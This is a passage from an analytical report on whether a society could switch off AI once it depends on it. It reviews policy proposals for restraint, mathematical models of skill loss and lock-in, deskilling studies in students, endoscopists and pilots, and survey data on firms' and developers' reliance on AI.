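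Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that advice, because the threshold might be decades away or restraint might never be needed. In the example, if p were 1%, an immediate shutdown would sacrifice 200 to prevent an expected loss of 100. Acting early makes sense if the early steps sacrifice little, and Barnett argues that his do. He recommends preparing for restraint without halting AI development yet.

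The rule can put a rough value on preparation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that evidence will one day raise p to 20%, by which time W has reached 3,000. Unprepared officials would leave the AI running and accept an expected loss of 2,000. If preparation had halved W to 1,500, they would shut the AI down and lose 500 less. A 10% chance of saving 500 makes preparation worth up to 50. If the evidence would instead raise p to 40%, unprepared officials would shut the AI down anyway and lose 3,000. Preparation would then save 1,500, and at the same 10% chance it would be worth up to 150.

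By this standard, some of Barnett's proposals look easy to defend, including research on chip monitoring, reporting of dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock support similar transparency measures, even though they assume AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They warn that regulating too early could stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but that waiting for certainty could leave too little time to build competent institutions. They want governments to gather information, test models and acquire flexible powers now, and to impose few restrictions until the need is clear. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

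Barnett would go further. He suggests that new AI chips should work only if they can securely report their location, and that governments should limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services. This would burden small firms from the start, and might also burden a hospital that wanted its own computers in case its supplier closed. The proposal also conflicts with Collingridge's preference for many small units. Keeping chips in a few large data centres makes training easier to stop, but more customers are affected when one of those centres fails.

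*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the broader objections that restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian states, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an overhang, where progress built up during a pause reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it. The essay still favours working hard to build the ability to steer or restrain AI. Most of these objections apply more strongly to using that ability than to building it, but a monitoring system concentrates some power as soon as it exists. A restriction that proved unnecessary might also make officials slower to believe the next warning.

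Barnett's five recommendations would help governments stop the next model, but none would provide fallbacks, such as trained nurses or a second supplier. Meanwhile, switching off the present models would keep getting more disruptive. Spending on fallbacks would reduce that disruption, and it would help in ordinary outages even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown.

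## Mathematical models of skill loss and dependence

Shutting AI down becomes permanently infeasible only if withdrawing it would remain highly disruptive, which depends largely on how quickly people can relearn work they have handed to machines. Several groups have tried to model this mathematically. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches the starkest conclusion, that human skill collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level of capability and that the loss is practically irreversible. However, that level depends heavily on the simulation's setup, and the paper's own equations don't support the claim of irreversibility.

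### Capability, delegation and two stable states

The model follows two quantities over time. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence), and delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's capability, K, uses the same scale as H and stays fixed. Human capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning, with α setting its speed. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, so the term includes (1 − D). It also includes (H + ε) because people learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows learning to begin from nothing, and (1 − H) slows learning as people approach mastery. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at rate β. People lose more skill when they have more of it and delegate more of their work.

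In the simulations, practice builds skill at a rate (α) of 0.05 per time step, and delegation erodes it at a rate (β) of 0.03. If a hospital's nurses have a skill level (H) of 0.8 and delegate 10% of triage to AI, their skill rises by about 0.005 per step. If they delegate half of it, their skill falls by about 0.008 per step.

Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄.

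In the first term, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term is social pressure, which has strength δ and grows with the population's average delegation, D̄. Both terms contain D(1 − D), so delegation changes slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

When K is below 1, these equations have two stable states. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Two hospitals with identical software could end up in opposite states because one started with more skilled nurses or less delegation. When K reaches 1, only the dependent state remains stable.

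### Where the threshold comes from

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, adding random variation and assuming that AI could do 70% of their tasks. They ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Average H stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The decline was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. The paper's title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey.

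The equations alone have no threshold at 0.85. When H starts at 0.95 and D at 0.02, H stays near 1 for every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some simulated people past the dividing line between the two states.

But the simulated people also start in a weaker position, with H around 0.8 and D around 0.1. At K = 0.85, the AI is better than they are from the start, so they immediately begin to delegate more. The two equations, solved from that starting point with the baseline rates and no randomness, also lead to dependence. This rough check isn't in the paper and leaves out the 70% limit on tasks, but it suggests that a more skilled population could live with much better AI without collapsing, so 0.85 is a poor candidate for a general limit.

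### Failures and compulsory practice

The simulations also suggest that people keep more skill when the AI is unreliable, because each failure makes them do the work themselves. At K = 0.9, average H ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.208 if it is unavailable in 12% of time steps, and 0.346 if it is unavailable in 25%. The model does not include harm from the failures, but patients could die if a hospital's triage software failed without warning one day in four.

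Planned practice would give nurses the same experience more safely. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises H from 0.159 to 0.305. (The first figure is higher than 0.127 because these runs include a 5% failure rate.) Park and colleagues report this as 92% more capability than without the requirement, but people in the simulation still lose more than two-thirds of full competence. Even with 40% practice, H reaches only 0.528. If the model is right, one day a week without AI would slow the loss of skill but leave a hospital with a weak fallback.

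People might use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of their model that has two skills and a fixed amount of time. Moving the freed time to the second skill raised total capability slightly, but only while AI was much worse at that skill than at the first. Once AI was good at both skills, people got worse at both.

### How long recovery takes

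According to the paper, a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover". In its model, learning proceeds at a rate of only αε when H is zero, so recovery takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. The supplement accordingly gives 2,000 time units for H to rise from 0 to 0.5 without AI.

This treats the initial pace as though it lasted throughout. Learning is slowest at the start and speeds up as H grows. By the time H reaches 0.01 it is about twice as fast, and by 0.09 about nine times. With D held at 0, integrating the first equation from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

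[ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01/1)] / 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α.

The answer is about 22 times shorter than the supplement's timescale. The table compares the two for several values of α.

| α per year | Years to reach H = 0.5, by integration | Years implied by 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 352 | 7,692 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 100 |

The paper's main text gives a third figure, 77.8 time units. Integrating from H = 0.01 instead of 0, with α = 0.05, produces almost exactly that number, so the main text and the supplement contradict each other.

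Recovery is slow in this model mainly because α is small. Making α ten times smaller would lengthen recovery tenfold, while making ε ten times smaller would lengthen it by only about half. Park and colleagues use an α of 0.05 in the simulations, 0.013 in a fit to school test scores, and 1.0 as a placeholder when they estimate forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. They don't state a unit for the 0.013, but it is most likely a yearly rate, because the test scores cover 19 years and a yearly rate gives declines of roughly the right size. At that rate, recovery from zero would take about 350 years, or between 120 and 570 across their 95% confidence interval.

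However, the rates that make recovery slow also make the loss slow. In the same fit, β is 0.004. Ten years of complete delegation would lower H from 0.64, the OECD average in 2003, to 0.61, and about eight years without AI would restore it. Lowering H to 0.01 would take a thousand years of complete delegation. The model produces a loss within a decade that takes centuries to repair only if fast forgetting from one field is combined with slow learning from another, and the paper doesn't identify any field that has both.

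An α of 0.013 is also implausible for training individual workers. Someone with no nursing skill can become a competent nurse in a few years, which implies an α above 1. A whole country would take longer if it had no one left to teach nursing, but not necessarily centuries.

Switching off all AI would force D to zero, and in these equations people then always begin to recover. They stay trapped in the dependent state only while AI remains available and they keep choosing it. After a shutdown, the problem is surviving the years before enough skill returns. T measures this period in the hospital formula.

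### The fit to school test scores

For their main empirical test, Park and colleagues used 102 mathematics results from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people online as a stand-in for delegation. With three parameters, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because much of the variation is between countries, and countries that score well in one round usually do so in the next. The model also needs a starting score for each country, but Park and colleagues don't count these as parameters. They compare their model with rivals using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. Their model has a BIC of 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decline. Counting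 fifteen starting scores as parameters would add about 69, making it worse than both.

The test also covers only the first equation. Internet use is an input, so the fit cannot show whether people delegate more as their skill declines, the feedback that produces the two stable states and the threshold. Most of the data predate chatbots. Each round of PISA tests different children, so a lower score may mean that those children learned less to begin with, whereas the model describes people losing skills they once had. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues say that scores fell less than the model predicted, and count this as a success too, because it would put calculator-like tools in the safe region.

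More recent scores are mixed. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that average mathematics scores in its member countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, and that 46% of students there use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Education systems outside the OECD lost only 8 points, according to its *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. That pattern would fit the model if member countries went online earlier, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Turkey, which is in the 15-country sample, gained 9 points in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, according to Bianet's *Turkey posts significant gains in PISA 2025 while socioeconomic gaps persist*. For a country with Turkey's 2022 score, the fitted equation implies a decline once more than about 58% of people are online, a share Turkey passed years ago. One country's scores over three years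 can't refute the model, but schools and their funding also matter.

Park and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They say that existing evidence supports the rates of skill loss but not the threshold or the two stable states, and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

### If GPT-4 had already crossed the line

To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the American bar exam. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averages 0.86, just above the threshold of 0.85, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, reaches 0.96. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, but every later model in the table is well above the threshold.

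Taken literally, this means the professions entered the danger zone more than three years ago. The lack of an obvious collapse doesn't disprove that, because the threshold determines the level skill eventually reaches, while the forgetting rate determines how quickly it gets there. At the rate Park and colleagues infer for airline pilots, 0.2% a month, H would take 29 years to halve even under complete delegation.

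More likely, exam scores are a bad measure of K, and Park and colleagues call them upper bounds on real competence. A model that passes a medical exam can't examine a patient, and the law may bar hospitals from letting it make decisions. The scores also don't predict the order of adoption well. GPT-4 scored 1.00 on the medical exam and 0.67 on programming, yet programmers have handed their work to AI much faster than doctors have.

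Governments can't use the threshold as a warning. If the exam scores measure K accurately, K crossed the threshold in 2023, and if they don't, nobody knows K's current value.

### Slow recovery from small disturbances

Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of human skill for two warning signs that can be detected without measuring K. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. They also tend to fluctuate more.

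Suppose nurses delegate more to the triage software during a busy week and then gradually return to their usual habits. Near the skilled state, the extra delegation in the model shrinks at a rate of γ(1 − K). With γ at 0.5, half of it is gone after about 3 time steps when K is 0.5, 14 when K is 0.9, and 139 when K is 0.99. As K rises, a hospital that keeps records of software use could notice that use takes longer to return to normal after each busy week.

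This warning would work best for a tipping point at K = 1, where the recovery time becomes infinite. At the claimed threshold of 0.85, the half-life is only about 9 steps. If chance or a weak starting position can cause a collapse there, recovery may slow only slightly beforehand. A hospital would also need years of consistent data, and a staffing change or software update could produce a similar pattern.

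### Decline without a way back

Sahoo models the capacity of institutions to question and change an AI's recommendations, the kind of judgement a government needs to recognise a reason for a shutdown. His central equation is simple. Each year, the capacity C becomes

C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09),

where D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and it loses the final 9% only if it doesn't use its capacity that year. An institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement therefore loses 17% a year. It keeps 39% of its capacity after five years, 16% after ten and 6% after fifteen. A second relation makes D rise as C falls, so the decline feeds on itself.

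When Sahoo varied the two rates, the point of irreversibility came after 8 to 50 years. He considers the result robust because such a point appears in every case. But his equation has no term for learning, so C can never rise. He also sets the threshold outside the equation, as the level of C below which he assumes institutions would find rebuilding too expensive. If training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year, C would settle at about 37%, even with complete delegation.

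His evidence for the rates is also weak. The studies he cites give losses ranging from 5% a year to 20% a month, on subjects as different as prison privatisation and short-term memory. As a historical test, he reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of the total budget. That can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even with correct figures, a budget cut that began before governments used AI to make decisions would provide little evidence about delegation to AI.

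Other models reach different results because they start from different assumptions. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people who delegate drift towards a default level of skill, which needn't be zero. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and allow AI to strengthen or weaken each. Depending on the settings, their equations produce gradual decline, the sudden loss of a stable state, or repeated cycles. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open empirical question.

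### Shared knowledge and a temporary halt

People who solve problems themselves also add to general knowledge, for example when a doctor works out an unusual diagnosis and tells her colleagues. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when people rely on AI for answers instead of making that effort. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on their own effort, general knowledge can eventually vanish, even though everyone still receives good personal advice.

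*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) models shared knowledge as a stock that loses a fixed fraction each year through ageing and gains an amount proportional to people's effort. If the loss is 5% a year, permanently halving effort eventually halves knowledge, but only about 40% of that decline happens in the first ten years. Knowledge collapses only if people also make less effort when there is less shared knowledge to build on.

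Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how much effort people withdraw when AI improves, although the result depends on it. They cite Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The programmers may have stopped thinking problems through, or they may have kept doing so in private chats. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn.

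Unlike Sahoo's model, this one allows recovery. A summary from MIT describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents, lasting until public knowledge is rebuilt beyond the tipping point, and then a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. This policy requires a government to switch off systems that people have come to rely on, so a country too dependent to accept that disruption couldn't use it.

### Lock-in without any loss of skill

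People can also become locked in to a technology while keeping all their skills. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a model of two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives every adopter a payoff of

a + r × n,

where a is how well the technology suits that adopter, n is the number of earlier adopters, and r is the benefit each of them adds. Adopters arrive in random order, choose once and keep their choice.

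Suppose hospitals are choosing between AI triage and triage by nurses with conventional software. For small hospitals, the initial benefit is 10 from the AI and 6 from the nurses, and for teaching hospitals these values are reversed. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.2 to its benefit, through better products or more trained staff. At first, each kind of hospital picks the option that suits it. But if AI happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra benefit exceeds 4, and every later hospital chooses it, including teaching hospitals. If more teaching hospitals had chosen early, later hospitals could all have chosen nurses instead.

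To get teaching hospitals to return to nurses, a government would have to pay each new adopter slightly more than 2 when AI was 30 ahead, and more than 16 when it was 100 ahead. This is why Arthur argues that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), calls the outcome "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", which is weaker than calling it irreversible. In the earlier paper, he says that a large enough subsidy could drive out the dominant technology.

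Lock-in also isn't inevitable in Arthur's model. Both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out, or if each new user makes a technology more expensive. AI might behave like that if demand pushed up the price of chips and electricity. But Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, whereas an AI supplier could charge little until hospitals had no alternative and then raise its prices.

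Arthur illustrates lock-in with drivers on an island choosing which side of the road to use. Once everyone else had chosen, paying individual drivers to change sides would achieve nothing. Moving everyone together can work. In 1967, after years of preparation, Sweden switched all its traffic from left to right in one morning. A government that ordered an AI shutdown would also move everyone at once, but hospitals that had used AI for many years might have to train nurses first, whereas Swedish drivers already knew how to drive.

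## Experiments and clinical studies on working without AI

To test whether people who work with AI keep their skills, researchers have begun taking the AI away and measuring how well they work without it. Some studies follow learners, who may never acquire a skill if AI does the work for them, and others follow experienced professionals, who may lose skills. If AI were shut down, a hospital would need its experienced staff in the first hours, and newly trained people if the shutdown lasted for years.

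### Students who lost access to GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without any help. Classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook, some could also ask a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and others could also ask a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

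Students without AI averaged 0.28 in practice and 0.32 in the exam, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 0.14 but lowered exam scores by 0.054, or 17%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30% for this loss, so the chatbot probably harmed learning. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 0.36 and left exam scores almost unchanged, although a loss of up to 9% would also fit the data.

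The plain chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, but its errors don't seem to explain the poor exam results. Bastani and colleagues attribute the results mainly to students relying on it for answers. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" They also didn't believe they had learned less, so people in their position might see no reason to practise more.

The school assigns students to classes at random, so apart from chance, the groups should have differed only in the help they received. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how one kind of practice affects individual learners. But the students did not lose an ability they once had, and they took each exam straight after practising, so the scores don't show whether they would still have been behind a month later. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen to a profession, since a nursing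 school, for example, could forbid the plain chatbot, use the tutoring version, or fail students who couldn't do triage alone.

Other evidence also suggests that hints do less harm than answers, and may help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to solve mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and about as much as those given human hints.

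### Puzzles and programming

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. The researchers randomly made AI help cheap for some participants and expensive for others, and those with cheap help asked for it more often. Participants' results with AI overstated how well they later did alone. A manager who judged nurses by their work with triage software would probably also overestimate how well they would cope if it were shut down. The experiment is weaker evidence that heavy use slows learning, because participants still chose how often to ask, and those who struggled may have asked more.

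*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025, looking for patterns of practice that suggest AI use. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the teams at two elite competitions, but not among users on those teams' rosters. Among newer programmers who reached the university competition, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-linked pattern tended to do better when working without AI.

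The study's explanation is that contests without AI admit people who use it to practise harder and exclude those who let it do the practice for them. If so, a hospital might keep staff who can work without AI by testing applicants without it. But nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, and the most talented or motivated may have used it differently. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The paper similarly warns that this gap can't be attributed to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

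### Experienced doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

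After the software arrived, the centres used it on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 648 colonoscopies done without AI in this period with 795 from the three months before the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

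A before-and-after comparison like this is weaker than a randomised trial because it also reflects everything else that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger and more often male in the later period. The result held after statistical adjustment for age and sex, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. If half the centres had waited to introduce AI, the suspension would have affected both groups, and comparing them would have been much more informative.

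Another reason for caution is that even with the software's help, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before it arrived. One explanation is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that working with AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, which would make the software look more useful than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist adds that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. They may have worked faster if their clinics had become busier.

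Even taken at face value, this loss would not make a shutdown infeasible. The doctors kept about 79% of their earlier detection rate. Withdrawing the software would immediately lower the rate from 25.3% to 22.4%, which means doctors would find adenomas in about three fewer patients in every hundred. That could lead to deaths over time, but a hospital could accept it if the software turned out to be dangerous.

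### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

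| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of colonoscopies with a finding: adenomas in Poland, polyps of at least 5 mm in Norway.*

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI.

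The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The software had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also shares the main weakness of the Polish study, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

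There is less evidence on training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but they compared only six doctors, using past records. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in diagnosis more widely and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Sánchez appraises nine studies, including the Polish one but not the Norwegian one.

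### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and Schooler tested airline pilots on tasks they had once mastered. According to Park and colleagues, 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness (keeping track of what the aircraft is doing), but their physical flying skills held up well. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since pilots still fly by hand for a few minutes on each flight but leave some of the mental work entirely to the computers.

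If that explanation is right, small amounts of regular practice can preserve a skill for years, and a hospital might need only short drills. But the failure rate doesn't show that automation caused the problem, or how much skill the average pilot had lost. A pilot who narrowly fails a test may need only an hour's revision, yet the model by Park and colleagues treats the failure rate as a 38% decline.

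Aviation also shows that an institution can respond before its members lose a skill completely. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less. Tests of individual pilots would not measure how much such advice, a co-pilot or a written checklist helps when the automation fails.

### How quickly skill returns

None of these studies measured how long a lost skill takes to recover, which matters more for reversing dependence than how much was lost at first. The Turkish students with the tutoring version were a separate group who had not first fallen behind, although Park and colleagues claim that they "recovered fully".

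To measure how long lost skills take to recover, researchers would have to test people without AI before they start using it, after months of use, and repeatedly after it is removed. The Norwegian trial did not test doctors without AI during the months they were using it, so it can't show whether doctors lost some skill and recovered it or never lost any.

How quickly people recover probably depends on what they have lost. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. Three months seems too short for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, and old habits of attention might return within days. A doctor who had never learned to recognise adenomas would need training, even if she concentrated well.

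### What individual tests leave out

A hospital can often do better than you would expect from its staff's individual scores, because it can ask a second doctor to check difficult cases, allow more time for each patient, bring back retired staff or return to older software.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point to the risk that medical departments will reorganise their work around AI and reduce human oversight. A hospital could then be unable to manage without AI even if its doctors kept all their skills.

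Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two readers examine each scan, or to screening with AI support. AI-supported screening detected more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0) and needed 44% less reading by staff. If a hospital cut its reading staff by the same 44% and the AI then stopped, the remaining staff would face nearly 80% more work than they could do, even though none of them had become worse at reading scans.

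The hospital could continue screening by having one person read each scan instead of two, though it would probably miss more cancers. This would need about half the original staff, and the hospital would still have 56%. Testing individual readers would not reveal the shortage or this workaround.

Switching the software off across a whole department would reveal more. The Polish centres did this routinely, and their patients still had colonoscopies on the days without AI. But the centres had kept their experienced doctors, and they gave up only one tool, on days chosen in advance. Doctors at Zhou's own hospital tried similar software for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. Neither the Polish centres nor Zhou's hospital had cut staff because of the AI.

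## Measuring dependence and possible warning signs

Measuring dependence means looking at whole organisations as well as individual skills, but most available statistics only count how many organisations use AI.

### How many firms use AI

The most regular U.S. figures on businesses' AI use come from a government survey of roughly 1.2 million businesses, with new results every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* includes later figures that the office company WeWork calculated from the same survey, showing a rise from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July.

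Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function, so a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements can answer yes. Under the old wording, Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, puts the share of firms using AI at 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025. With the new wording, the reported share nearly doubled in three months, but Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* against reading this jump as growth in adoption.

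Estimates of AI use also depend on whom researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment because large firms use it more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. In a four-country survey of company executives, 78% of American firms used some form of AI, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026), a Japanese article about a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. That survey took place at about the same time as the one that produced the 18% figure, but it counted several technologies, including machine learning for data processing, which probably explains part of the gap.

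Firms' plans to use AI have predicted their actual use reasonably well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June matched this. By May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. These plans can therefore give a government some warning that AI use will rise, but they don't show whether firms are becoming dependent on it.

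### Use without dependence

Goldschlag points out that the word "use" covers very different businesses. One firm's workers may need AI to make the product it sells, while another firm has only automated its customer service. If AI stopped, the first firm might have to close, while the second might need staff to take customers' calls.

Much of the present use looks shallow. In the four-country survey, 89% of firms saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. Of their firms, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among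 the owners who used AI, 84% said it had not changed their workforce. A firm that still employs everyone it had before AI should usually be able to go back to its old methods.

MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey in which 64% of the workers who used AI did so mainly for tasks such as drafting, summarising and brainstorming. Only 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

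A small effect on productivity doesn't rule out dependence. Suppose a hospital replaces a good paper system with software that works equally well. Its productivity stays the same, but ten years later nobody remembers how to use the forms. Averages can also hide the few organisations that would be in serious trouble without AI, and one of those might run the electricity grid.

The US Chamber of Commerce came closer to asking about dependence in a survey summarised in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Of the small businesses using AI, 78% said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. These are predictions by people who may never have tried going without AI, and the Chamber lobbies for business. Slower growth is also well short of serious harm, and even a bakery that uses AI to write its newsletter could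 truthfully agree with both statements.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster (METR, 2026). The experiment also unintentionally produced some evidence about dependence. METR recruited 57 open-source developers, who each submitted tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

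Between 30% and 50% of developers in METR's study said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR also found it harder to recruit people and keep them in the study. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

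METR's own account is more cautious than The Next Web's conclusion that "the dependency has outpaced the evidence". METR attributes the reluctance mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, and notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in an earlier study to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

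The measured losses from going without AI were modest. Developers who had taken part in the earlier study completed tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though both estimates are also compatible with AI having slowed them down. If the 18% estimate is right, forbidding AI made tasks take about 22% longer, which a company could survive. But the developers had withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the true loss could be much larger.

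Researchers could help separate preference from dependence by offering developers randomly chosen pay rates to work without AI. If nearly everyone accepted at $150 an hour, refusals at $50 would mostly reflect how unpleasant or slow developers found the work. If many couldn't finish the tasks however much they were paid, that would be much better evidence of dependence. METR is considering higher pay, but its aim is to reduce bias in its productivity estimates.

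The experiment also suggests that dependence may become harder to measure as it grows. To learn what would happen if AI were gone, researchers need people who will work without it, and the people who rely on it most are the least likely to volunteer.

### Signs of dependence in conversations

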